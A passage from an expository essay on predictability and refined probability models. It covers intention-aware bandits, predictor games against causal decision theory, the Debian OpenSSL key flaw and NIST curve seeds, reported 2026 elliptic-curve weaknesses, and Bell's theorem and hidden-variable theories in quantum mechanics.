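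They prove a result that makes the objection precise. Suppose the learner observes every cause of an action, except for random noise that affects nothing else. Once it accounts for those causes, knowing which action the agent intended does not change the predicted result of any action. In the casino, for example, a program that receives drink and lights as inputs can look up the right column, and its own inclination adds no information.

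The result requires the learner to use those inputs in its estimates; it isn't enough for designers to be able to inspect them. Suppose drink and lights incline a program towards a machine, but a separate bandit algorithm makes the final choice and tracks only one win rate per machine. That algorithm's win rate stays at 30 percent until someone gives it either the inputs or the program's intended choice.

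The objection also fails when the intention belongs to someone else. Schulte and Poupart describe a footballer near the goal who shoots only when fit and scores only if the goalkeeper is unfit. Each is fit half the time, and the coach cannot see the player's fitness. Half of the shots the coach observes are goals. If the coach orders a shot regardless of what the player intends, the chance of a goal is a quarter, because the player may be injured. If the player was about to pass, the chance is zero. The coach can infer the player's fitness from the player's intention, so the best policy here is to follow that intention.

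So the criterion is most useful when a program learns from people or supervises them. Skalnes gives the example of a computer in a steering wheel that senses which way the driver is about to turn and makes the final decision. The driver may be reacting to something the computer cannot detect. The method requires the computer to sense the driver's choice accurately and act before the road conditions change.

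*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to override a patient's or doctor's decision. It proposes learning from whether patients took their assigned treatment, which also gives partial information about hidden differences between them. Park and Lee similarly restrict their algorithms to actions an experimenter can carry out, because a counterfactual can be clearly defined mathematically but impossible to test.

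### Sequences of decisions

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee extend the method to agents that act repeatedly and whose actions change what happens next. At each step, the system observes the current state, intercepts the intended action and decides what to do. If it treats the state and the intended action together as one larger state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard planning methods can solve.

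They prove that the best counterfactual policy is never worse than the best policy that ignores intentions, which is Good's argument again. The two policies are equally good if no hidden variable influences both the intended action and what follows.

One example is a shop where a manager decides whether to restock, and hidden factors affect both the manager's judgement and the result. The expected reward at each step is 0.1 if the system does what the manager intends and 0.9 if it does the opposite, whether or not the shop already has stock.

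They also adapt a standard learning algorithm to intercept intentions. In simulations with 5,000 episodes of ten decisions each, the original algorithm's regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes, while the adapted version's grew more and more slowly. They prove that in some environments any algorithm that ignores intentions loses at least 0.08 units of reward per decision on average, however long it trains.

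These results assume that the hidden factors are redrawn at each step, like the flood surge at the bridge. A factor that persists, like the crack in the pier, would make earlier intentions informative too, so the current state and intention would no longer be enough.

Skalnes also points out that overriding one intention can alter the next. If the computer changes a driver's turn signal, the driver's next steering movement is partly a response to that change. The system can still learn how well its own policy works, but it doesn't observe what the driver would have done if left alone. Skalnes leaves open how to estimate that.

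A system that relies on human intentions needs a human to keep forming them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee therefore study systems that may consult a person only part of the time, such as a self-driving car that can ask for the driver's input for at most 10 percent of a journey. In their simulations, a system with a 10 percent limit did only slightly better than one that ignored the person, while a system with a 90 percent limit did about as well as one that consulted the person at every step.

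## Random choices that someone else can predict

The gambler in the greedy casino profits from switching machines only while the payouts stay fixed. Against an opponent who foresees the switch, the gambler needs to make a choice that the opponent can't predict, and may mistakenly believe that a choice is unpredictable.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, designed a game based on this mistake, called "Predictors exist". A player faces Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices with near-perfect accuracy. In each round, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. Leaving ends the game and is worth 0. A player who says the number Omega predicted loses 1 unit of utility, and the game repeats. A player who says the other number gains 3, and the game ends.

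### Two models of the same game

Suppose the player assumes that Omega's prediction is independent of what the player is about to do. Let p be the probability that Omega has predicted "zero". If p is at least one half, the player says "one" and expects to win with probability p. If p is lower, the player says "zero" and expects to win with probability 1 − p. Either way, the player expects to win at least half the time, so a round seems to be worth at least:

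0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

That is better than leaving. But Omega has predicted the choice this reasoning leads to, so the player loses 1. If the player keeps the same assumption, each new round looks just as attractive, and the player keeps losing forever.

A better model includes the probability m that Omega's prediction matches the player's choice. One round is then worth 3(1 − m) − m, or 3 − 4m. A plan to play until the first win is worth 3 − m/(1 − m), because the player collects 3 once and loses an average of m/(1 − m) rounds beforehand.

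| Omega's accuracy (m) | Value of one round | Value of playing until a win |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.6 | −6 |
| 99% | −0.96 | −96 |
| 100% | −1 | Losses without limit |

Refusing to play is optimal whenever Omega is right more than three times in four.

The player may still be right about the averages. If the player says "zero" in half of all rounds, an accurate Omega predicts "zero" in about half of them, so p is one half. The player's mistake is to assume that the predictions and the choices vary independently. Both depend on how the player makes decisions, which Omega knows, so the player's decision process is a confounder, like the weight of the carts at the bridge.

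### Causal decision theory

A player could lose this game through ignorance of Omega's skill. But causal decision theory, one of the main philosophical accounts of rational choice, recommends playing even to someone who knows how good Omega is. The theory judges an action only by what it causes. It therefore holds fixed the probability of everything the action can't influence, including predictions that someone has already made, just as the do-operator cut the gambler's choice off from its causes. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, uses the probabilities that hold given that the agent takes the action. If s stands for the facts that action a can't influence, the two theories maximise:

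Causal: Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Evidential: Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always get the $1,000,000.

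Causal decision theorists usually end up poorer in this problem, but they can reply that they chose the best option given what was already in the boxes. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case where that reply is harder to make, because the agent could have walked away without paying anything.

### The Adversarial Offer

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both know her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

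Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds money only if the seller was wrong. Its expected value is 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average. Evidential decision theory recommends buying nothing.

Causal decision theory recommends buying a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted the first or second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. The buyer therefore values one of the boxes at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least 50 cents from buying it. After he pays, he treats his choice as evidence about the prediction and agrees with the seller that his box is worth only 75 cents.

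The buyer knows how accurate the seller is, but his decision rule makes him ignore this. His losses therefore can't be blamed on a bad model of his opponent, as the player's losses in Armstrong's game could be.

The seller's predictions do not need to be very accurate, because she can adjust the prize. If she is right 55 percent of the time, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 still attracts the buyer and earns the seller a profit. Many people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by 2020 and had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost.

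In a second version, the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But on Monday, a buyer who follows causal decision theory treats his Tuesday choice like any other event. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents.

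### Randomising, ratifying and learning

The most direct reply is to toss a coin. If the seller can't predict how it lands, a buyer who uses it to choose a box finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. Tossing the same coin also reduces Omega's accuracy to 50 percent and makes Armstrong's game worth 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give two reasons why this doesn't rescue causal decision theory. First, a buyer who follows the theory never strictly prefers to toss a coin. He may toss one only when the two boxes look equally good, and if he settles such ties alphabetically instead, he still follows the theory and still loses. Second, the seller may watch the buyer and empty both boxes if he tosses a coin, which would cost him his whole dollar. Under causal decision theory he should then pick a box instead, which brings back the original loss.

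A second reply restricts the buyer to ratifiable choices. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best, by the standards of causal decision theory, once the buyer knows he is going to make it. Taking either box fails this test, because the buyer would then expect the money to be in the other. Declining fails too, because the seller has probably foreseen it and filled both boxes. If the buyer has an unpredictable coin, a 50–50 toss is the only ratifiable choice. If the seller leaves the boxes empty for anyone she expects to toss a coin, no choice is ratifiable, and the buyer gets no guidance from the rule.

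Armstrong proposes letting the agent learn a better causal model, an approach he calls ACDT, for (a)causal decision theory. Like causal decision theory, it starts from a diagram of what causes what and removes the arrows that lead into the agent's decision. It then considers diagrams with extra arrows leading out of the decision, including one to Omega's prediction, and uses experience to find which diagram predicts best. The arrow to the prediction can stand in for the common cause of the decision and the prediction, which is the agent's way of deciding, so it need not represent an influence that runs backwards in time.

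For example, suppose an agent gives a 1 percent probability to a diagram with the extra arrow, in which Omega always matches the agent's choice, and 99 percent to a diagram without it, in which Omega matches half the time. Each loss doubles the odds of the arrow. After seven losses the odds are 128 to 99, the expected chance of a match is above three quarters, and the agent leaves. Ordinary causal decision theory in effect gives the arrow a prior probability of zero, so no run of losses changes its recommendation.

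| Version | Coin the opponent can't predict | Ratifiable choices only | ACDT with enough experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors exist | Gains 2 on average | Works only with the coin | Leaves |
| Adversarial Offer | Gains at least $0.50 on average | Works only with the coin | Declines |
| Same offer, but boxes empty for coin tossers | Loses $1 | No choice qualifies | Declines |
| Offer to cancel for $0.20 | Refuses to pay, then gains | Works only with the coin | Refuses both offers |

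ACDT handles all four versions, but only after it has seen enough similar games. An agent that faces the Adversarial Offer once, with no history of similar games, has no evidence for the extra arrow. It could learn from watching other players, but only after learning that their results are relevant to its own. It may also mistake an ordinary correlation for an influence and need more trials to correct the error.

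Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two further repairs. An agent could choose a single plan for both days and stick to it. That avoids the 20-cent payment, since buying nothing is plainly better, but it doesn't change the one-day offer. Or the agent could use a range of probabilities and judge each box by the least favourable one. Such an agent declines both boxes in the one-day offer and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They count this as a substantial change to the theory, and they call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to the orthodox version.

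A defender could still say that nobody meets such sellers. This is more plausible for people than for computer programs, because anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can run it in advance and see what it will do.

### Pseudorandom numbers and the Debian flaw

A program could protect itself with random numbers, but most random numbers in software are pseudorandom, which means a fixed procedure computes them from a starting value. If the procedure is good, someone who can't guess the starting value can't tell the sequence from coin tosses, but anyone who knows both the procedure and the starting value can predict every number.

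In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, removed two lines from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. The lines had triggered warnings from a tool that looks for memory errors. But one of them fed nearly all the unpredictable data into OpenSSL's random number generator. Without it, the only thing that varied from one run to the next was the process ID, a number that Linux assigns to each running program. By default there were only about 32,768 of these.

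People used this library to make the secret keys that let them log in to servers. A given type of computer could produce only about 32,768 different keys of any one kind and length, though users believed that each key came from a far larger set. If all of these keys were equally likely, 214 such computers would be enough for an even chance that two had the same key.

The Debian developer Luciano Bello found the flaw, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. Owners could not have discovered it by examining their own keys, because each key looked random. An owner would have thought a stranger had effectively no chance of guessing the key, but someone who knew about the flaw had a 1 in 32,768 chance per guess, and anyone with the full list was certain to succeed by trying every key.

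Months of safe use were also weak evidence that a key was secure. By crossing a bridge once, the traveller learned that its pier was sound, but the risk to these keys depended on what other people knew. The announcement changed that risk for every affected computer on the same day, so it was a common cause, like the batch of bad steel.

The refined model also showed which keys were safe. Debian published lists of the weak keys and a tool for checking against them, so owners could replace only the bad ones, much as doctors test for the gene before prescribing abacavir. Some keys made on unaffected computers needed replacing too. DSA, a common type of key, uses a new secret number for every signature, and anyone who can guess that number can work out the key. So a DSA key made on an unaffected computer was still exposed if its owner had used it to sign anything on an affected one.

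The Debian flaw was an accident, but people can also make random numbers predictable on purpose. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Its output looked random to ordinary users, but anyone with the right secret could predict it. Whether a number is random therefore depends on who is trying to predict it. An agent that relies on randomness for protection has to consider the best model any opponent might have, as well as its own.

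### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

The backdoor gave people a reason to distrust other numbers from the NSA. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published elliptic curves for encryption and digital signatures. The curves under suspicion had the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Cook explains that their security depends on a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. As far as anyone knew, nearly every value of b was safe, but someone might secretly know of rare exceptions.

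The standard derived each b by putting a published number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input. This made it impractical to choose a weak b and work backwards to a seed, but the NSA could still have tried seeds until one gave a weak curve. The seeds looked random, and the NSA had supplied them without explanation. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who was said to have generated them, recalled hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find a sentence that hashed to any of the seeds.

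Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves to timestamps. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a prize for the solution three years earlier, describes and reproduces the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Someone had started drand48, an ordinary random number generator, from the computer's clock. They took its output 20 bytes at a time and tried each block as a seed until one gave a valid curve. The seed for the widely used curve P-256 was the 1,842nd block in a sequence that began on 16 August 1997.

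This greatly limits the NSA's choice, but it does not prove that the agency acted honestly, since it could have picked a convenient time. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously assumes that the NSA could choose freely among the first 16 suitable curves from each second, which gives about a billion (2³⁰) possibilities. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a possible attack that required choosing among 2⁷⁰ seeds, about a trillion times as many. With a billion tries, the NSA could expect to find a weak curve only if the weakness affected at least about one curve in a billion.

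The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the gaps. The allowance of 16 curves per second is meant to cover them.

In both this case and Debian's, apparently random numbers turned out to come from a small set, with opposite consequences. Debian's keys had to stay secret, so a small set made them easy to guess. The curve seeds were public, and the fear was that the NSA had picked them from a huge number of candidates, which a small set made much less plausible.

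The discovery changed advice only slightly. Anthropic told readers they didn't need to do anything, because most researchers already trusted the curves, but Valsorda said he would now recommend them over Curve25519, a popular alternative that Bernstein had designed.

### A weakness in the mathematics

Less than seven weeks later, Valsorda was advising people to move away from both. On 2 December 2026 the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies. On 5 December OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic confirming that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are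 in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

The weaknesses don't depend on where the seeds came from. The October result made it implausible that the NSA had rigged the choice of curve, but it couldn't show that the mathematics shared by all such curves was sound. Private keys in this kind of encryption also involve a different sort of apparent chance. A public key completely determines its private key, which looks random to an outsider only because working it out would take too long. A better algorithm can change that without any new fact about the key or its owner.

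Experts disagree about which methods are at risk. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. His main evidence is that the NSA told organisations to look for these curves but did not list the older method RSA or the larger curve P-384. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack. The companies' statement supports Valsorda's view that somebody had found a weakness, but it doesn't show which curves are affected. Hurst adds that the planned move to post-quantum methods is the right response either way.

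The new methods cannot protect messages that have already been sent. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt once they can, and Valsorda expects that they may read connections without post-quantum protection much sooner than anticipated. Even if a sender reasonably judged a message safe, they cannot take it back when someone else's model improves.

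## Quantum mechanics: whether hidden variables could make its noise predictable

Debian's weak keys looked random only to people who didn't know how the software generated them. Quantum measurements also give results that look random, and physicists have argued since the 1920s about whether a fuller theory could predict them. Several theorems now limit what such a theory could do, so quantum mechanics is the best candidate for a stochastic model that no refinement can improve.

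### The Born rule and hidden variables

Many particles have a property called spin. To measure it, an experimenter sends a particle between two magnets, which always deflect it in one of two directions, up or down relative to the magnets' orientation.

Quantum mechanics describes the particle with a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result. The Born rule gives the probability of each result as the square of its amplitude's size. If the particle's spin points up and the magnets point at an angle θ to it, the probability of the result "up" is cos²(θ/2). This is 100 percent at 0°, about 85 percent at 45° and 50 percent at 90°.

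In standard quantum mechanics, nothing beyond the wave function helps to predict a measurement's result. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that the wave function leaves something out. Oldofredi (2026), in *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, explains their argument with a pair of entangled particles, which share one wave function and have none of their own. If two experimenters measure the particles' spins in the same direction, they always get opposite results, so measuring one particle reveals the other's result, however far away it is. If measuring one particle can't instantly change the other, the distant particle must already have had a value that the wave function omits.

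The missing quantities became known as hidden variables. A theory that supplied them would be a refinement of quantum mechanics if its predictions, averaged over those variables, matched the Born rule.

### Bell's theorem

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no hidden-variable theory of the kind Einstein wanted can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and each receives one particle of a pair. Each chooses setting 0 or 1, measures the particle, and gets +1 or −1. Suppose every pair leaves its source with four results already fixed: a₀ and a₁ for Alice's two settings, and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's.

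These fixed results cannot meet all four conditions, which require them to disagree when both people choose setting 1 and agree for the other three combinations of settings. The three agreements require a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁ and a₁ = b₀, which makes all four results equal, so a₁ and b₁ agree too. A pair can therefore meet at most three of the four conditions, or 75 percent.

The CHSH inequality, which takes its name from the initials of Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, turns this into a limit on averages. For a single pair, define:

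S = a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

Since b₀ and b₁ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. So S is +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. The limit also holds if the hidden variables fix only probabilities, because each result in the formula then becomes an average between −1 and +1.

*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) gives settings for which quantum mechanics exceeds the limit. For the entangled pair it uses, the average product of the two results is minus the cosine of the angle between the two measurement directions. Alice measures at 0° or 90°, and Bob at 225° or 135°. The first three averages are then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the fourth is −1/√2, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83. The results meet the four conditions about 85 percent of the time, compared with at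 most 75 percent for fixed results.

Bacciagaluppi, Hermens and Leegwater (2026), in *Extending Bell's Theorem*, separate the assumptions behind the limit. Write λ for the hidden variables.

- Parameter independence: given λ, the probabilities of Alice's results do not depend on Bob's setting, and vice versa.
- Outcome independence: given λ and both settings, Alice's result carries no further information about Bob's.
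- Measurement independence: the distribution of λ does not depend on the settings.

The first two together make up locality. The third is the assumption in the refinement formula that h does not vary with the agent's action. If a confounder influenced both the settings and λ, each of the four averages could come from a different mix of pairs, and S could be as high as 4.

### What the experiments have ruled out

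Experiments have repeatedly found values of S above 2. Early ones left two loopholes. Detectors missed many particles, so the detected ones might have been unrepresentative, and in some tests a signal could have passed between the two sides in time to affect the result. Later experiments closed both loopholes simultaneously. Del Santo and Gisin conclude that local hidden variables are ruled out beyond reasonable doubt, and that any future theory must account for this.

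A confounder is harder to exclude. Experimenters have let thousands of volunteers choose the settings, or used light from distant quasars to choose them, and S still exceeded 2. Bacciagaluppi and colleagues think these tests make an accidental common cause hugely implausible. But the tests don't exclude a law of nature that ties λ to the settings, for example through influences that run backwards in time. A small dependence would be enough to explain the results.

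Another possibility is a hidden influence that travels faster than light. An experiment with entangled photons over 18 kilometres found that, under plausible assumptions about the Earth's motion, such an influence would have to travel at least about 10,000 times as fast as light.

Bell's theorem therefore limits the rewriting described at the start, in which the environment draws every result in advance and stores it in a table. Such a table can still reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics, but the entry for Alice's result may have to depend on what Bob measures far away.

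### De Broglie-Bohm theory

One hidden-variable theory accepts this dependence. Louis de Broglie presented it in 1927, and David Bohm rediscovered and extended it in 1952. In de Broglie-Bohm theory, also called pilot-wave theory, every particle has a definite position at all times, and the wave function guides its motion. For a single particle without spin, the guiding equation is:

dQ/dt = (ħ/m) · Im(∇ψ/ψ)

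Here Q is the particle's position, m is its mass, ħ is Planck's reduced constant, and ψ is the wave function. Im means the imaginary part, and ∇ψ measures how ψ changes from place to place around the particle. The equation is deterministic. With entangled particles, each particle's velocity can depend on the positions of all the others at that moment, however distant they are, so the theory violates parameter independence.

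Fankhauser (2024), in *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics*, works through a spin measurement in this theory. A beam of particles enters the magnets with spins at 90° to them, so the Born rule gives a 50 percent chance of "up". The magnets split the wave into two branches. Each particle's starting position determines its result, because particles that start in the upper half of the beam follow the upper branch and those that start in the lower half follow the lower branch.

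Half the particles go up because half start in the upper half. More generally, the theory assumes that positions follow the Born rule, a condition called quantum equilibrium. Once this holds, the equations of motion preserve it. The probabilities are the same as in standard quantum mechanics, but they describe ignorance of where each particle is.

An observer who detects which half of the beam contains the particle still cannot predict the next result. The detector becomes entangled with the particle, and from then on only the part of the wave in that half guides the particle. The particle is again equally likely to be above or below the middle of this narrower beam, and which side it is on determines the next result. Bacciagaluppi and colleagues use the same reasoning to dismiss a "sub-quantum demon" that could read positions without disturbing the wave, because no physical observer could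 do that.

Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì argued in 1992 that in quantum equilibrium nobody can know more about a particle's position than the Born rule allows. Manero, Muciño and Okon (2025), in *A disputable assumption behind the empirical equivalence*, object that the proof assumes all knowledge is stored in the positions of things, such as ink on paper or a pointer on a dial. They argue that the velocities of particles in a measuring device could hold more information. They admit that this would make pilot-wave theory very strange, since people could know things they could not write down. If nobody observes such knowledge, they count that against the theory.

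### A bet on a spin

Suppose a bettor may predict the result of each spin measurement in Fankhauser's beam. A correct prediction wins 1 unit of utility and a wrong one loses 1.20. Declining to predict is worth 0.

Under standard quantum mechanics, either prediction has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.20 = −0.10, so the bettor should decline. Under de Broglie-Bohm theory, predicting "up" is certain to win if the particle is in the upper half of the beam and certain to lose if it is in the lower half. The bettor can't see which half it is in, and the average is again −0.10.

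| Theory and evidence | Best policy | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum mechanics | Decline | 0 |
| De Broglie-Bohm, position hidden | Decline | 0 |
| De Broglie-Bohm, position visible | Predict from the position | 1 |
| Any theory with a clue that is right 75% of the time | Follow the clue | 0.45 |

Replacing a stochastic theory with a deterministic one does not change the best policy here, but an observable clue about the result does if it is right more than about 54.5 percent of the time. Fankhauser distinguishes determinism, which concerns whether the full state of the world fixes the result, from predictability, which concerns whether anyone can use observable facts to forecast it.

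The same is true when the stakes are catastrophic. If a wrong prediction cost 500, half of the bets would be certain disasters in de Broglie-Bohm theory, whereas every bet would carry a 50 percent risk of disaster in standard quantum mechanics. Given anything the bettor can find out, the expected loss is 249.50 in both theories.

The bettor also cannot learn from experience, whereas the traveller learned by crossing the bridge once. Each new particle's position is drawn independently, so earlier results give no information about it.

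### A theorem against better predictions

People cannot read the hidden variable in de Broglie-Bohm theory, but another theory might contain one that they can. Colbeck and Renner (2011), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, set out to prove that no such extra information, whatever its form, could improve on quantum theory's predictions even slightly. They require only that someone can access the information at any time and that its behaviour does not depend on when or where it is accessed.

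The central step uses entangled pairs that always agree when Alice and Bob measure in the same direction. If their directions differ by 9°, the Born rule gives a 0.62 percent chance of disagreement. Alice's and Bob's directions alternate along a chain, each 9° further round than the last. After 20 steps the direction has turned 180°, so "up" means what "down" meant at the start.

Suppose a clue makes "up" 60 percent likely at the first direction. Each step can change that probability by no more than the chance of disagreement, so 20 steps can change it by at most about 12 percentage points. But the direction has reversed by the end of the chain, so the probability of "up" must be 40 percent there, a change of 20 points. Therefore no clue can give 60 percent odds every time.

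With 20 steps, a clue can move the probability away from 50 percent by at most about 6 percentage points on average. With 200 steps of 0.9°, the limit is about 0.6 points. Quantum mechanics allows any number of steps, so the average shift must be zero.

Colbeck and Renner then extend the result to unequal probabilities by adding a second measurement that divides the outcomes into equally likely parts. For example, an outcome with 80 percent probability might be divided into four parts of 20 percent each, which makes five equally likely parts when the other 20 percent outcome is included. They reason that if no extra information can improve the prediction of these five parts, none can improve the original 80–20 prediction.

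### The free-choice assumption

The argument about the chain works only if Alice's probabilities, given the clue, stay the same whatever Bob measures. Colbeck and Renner derive this by assuming that experimenters can choose their settings freely. They define a free choice as one that is uncorrelated with everything outside its future light cone, the region that a signal from it could reach at or below the speed of light. They also assume that quantum mechanics gives the right statistics and correctly describes the measuring process on small scales.

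By this definition, de Broglie-Bohm theory violates free choice, because Bob's setting can affect Alice's particle instantly. Ghirardi and Romano reject that conclusion in *About possible extensions of quantum theory* (2013). They argue that experimenters in de Broglie-Bohm theory can set their magnets however they like, and that the definition adds a ban on distant influences that has nothing to do with free will. They think the main issue is whether anyone can access the hidden variables. If nobody can, the influences cannot carry messages and do not conflict with relativity in practice.

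In *A short note on the concept of free choice*, Colbeck and Renner (2013) reply that a choice is free if it is correlated only with things it could have caused. They note that Bell described free variables similarly.

The dispute matters less to the bettor than to a philosopher of free will, because hidden variables that nobody can read don't help with a bet, whichever definition is right. If people could read the variable behind each half of an entangled pair, they could send messages faster than light, as Ghirardi and Romano agree.

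### Lin's objection

Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, locates the mistake in the extension to unequal probabilities instead. Dividing the results into equally likely parts transforms the system, and Colbeck and Renner assume that this changes any rival theory's predictive power in the same way as it changes quantum mechanics'. According to Lin, this assumes what they want to prove. The theorem would then hold only when quantum mechanics leaves the result completely certain or completely uncertain, as in a 50–50 spin measurement. Lin also argues that the free-choice assumption is unnecessary, since a ban on faster-than-light messages is enough.

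Between these extremes, Lin describes a class of models in which reading a hidden variable gives better predictions than the Born rule. Suppose quantum mechanics gives "up" a probability of 80 percent. In the best of these models, someone who reads the variable can predict "up" with certainty in 60 percent of cases and has 50–50 odds in the other 40 percent. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, matching the Born rule. Lin proves that no model in this class can do better and conjectures that the same limit applies to all theories.

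That would be enough to reverse a policy. If a correct prediction of "up" wins 1 and a wrong one loses 5, betting on the Born rule alone is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.20, so the bettor should decline. A bettor who knew the variable could bet only when "up" was certain and gain an average of 0.60 per measurement.

Lin's models show that a ban on faster-than-light messages does not rule out such a variable, but they are not evidence that one exists. Fankhauser similarly concluded that the ban rules out better predictions for maximally entangled pairs, whose individual results are 50–50, but not for some less entangled pairs. Del Santo and Gisin still present the theorem in its general form, while noting that critics have questioned the extension. The case against better prediction is therefore strongest for 50–50 results.

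### If quantum equilibrium failed

The physicist Antony Valentini treats the Born rule as a temporary condition of matter. He thinks particles in the early universe could have started with a different distribution of positions and then mixed until they reached quantum equilibrium, much as hot and cold water mix to one temperature. Oldofredi reports that critics doubt that Valentini's proof shows this mixing must happen. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì instead assume that a typical universe is in equilibrium from the start.

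In *Pilot-wave theory and the search for new physics*, Valentini (2024) suggests looking for exceptions in the cosmic microwave background, in particles left over from the early universe, in radiation from black holes and in high-energy collisions.

If a source sent 60 percent of its particles into the upper half of the beam, the bettor could discover this by counting. Predicting "up" would then be worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.20 = 0.12, and the best policy would be to bet. The Born rule would be wrong for that source, and this would not be a refinement because the new probabilities do not average to the old ones.

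Fankhauser considers another kind of failure, in which the Born rule still holds on average but a "magic prediction box" shows which half of the beam each particle is in. The bettor would then win every time. Alice could also use the box to send messages to Bob. She could make Bob's entangled particle go up every time by reversing either the polarity of her magnetic field or its gradient (the direction in which it grows stronger), but not both, whenever her own particle is in the lower half. If she did this only for particles in the upper half, Bob's would go down every time. According to *De Broglie-Bohm Quantum Mechanics* (2024), nobody sees such signals in equilibrium because the distant influences, though still present, cancel out on average.

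*The trouble with pilot-wave theory* (2024) adds that people who controlled such matter could track particles without significantly disturbing their waves. They could then tell apart quantum states that normally cannot be distinguished reliably, which would break the standard forms of quantum cryptography.

Nobody has found matter out of equilibrium. In *First constraint on Born-rule violations at high-energy colliders* (July 2026), Valentini and Varma reported a new limit on such violations, using 1986 data on 84,423 electron-positron collisions at the SLAC laboratory. The Born rule predicts how many particles should scatter at each angle, and they tested whether the real pattern was a blurred version of that prediction.

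They measured the blur in terms of the cosine of the scattering angle and found, with 95 percent confidence, that its standard deviation is below 0.042. The best fit was 0.024, but grouping the data into intervals of 0.05 would produce about that much blur without any new physics. They expect present and planned colliders to improve the limit by less than a factor of 100.

The result limits one kind of failure at one collision energy. It also describes only the overall pattern, so it can't rule out information that would predict individual collisions while leaving the averages unchanged.

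### Certified randomness

Bell's theorem also has a practical use. Debian's users could not spot the flaw by looking at their keys, but a Bell test can detect a similar fault. If a device's two halves cannot communicate and the device cannot foresee the settings, then reading results from a list prepared in advance cannot produce an S above 2. A higher value therefore shows that no such list existed, even if the buyer doesn't trust the manufacturer.

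Kulikov and Storz (2024), in *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification*, point out that generating random numbers with a Bell test seems circular, because choosing the measurement settings already requires random numbers. One answer is randomness expansion, which turns a small supply of good random numbers into a larger one. Another is randomness amplification, which turns imperfect random numbers into better ones, though both methods need some unpredictability to begin with.

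A public beacon could broadcast random numbers for lotteries or audits, and *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) applies a Bell test to such numbers. Even if the physics is certified, the operator could draw the numbers early and read them before anyone else. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) therefore proposes that a network of verifiers generate and sign the numbers jointly, so users don't have to trust the beacon alone.

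### Coin tosses, weather and drug reactions

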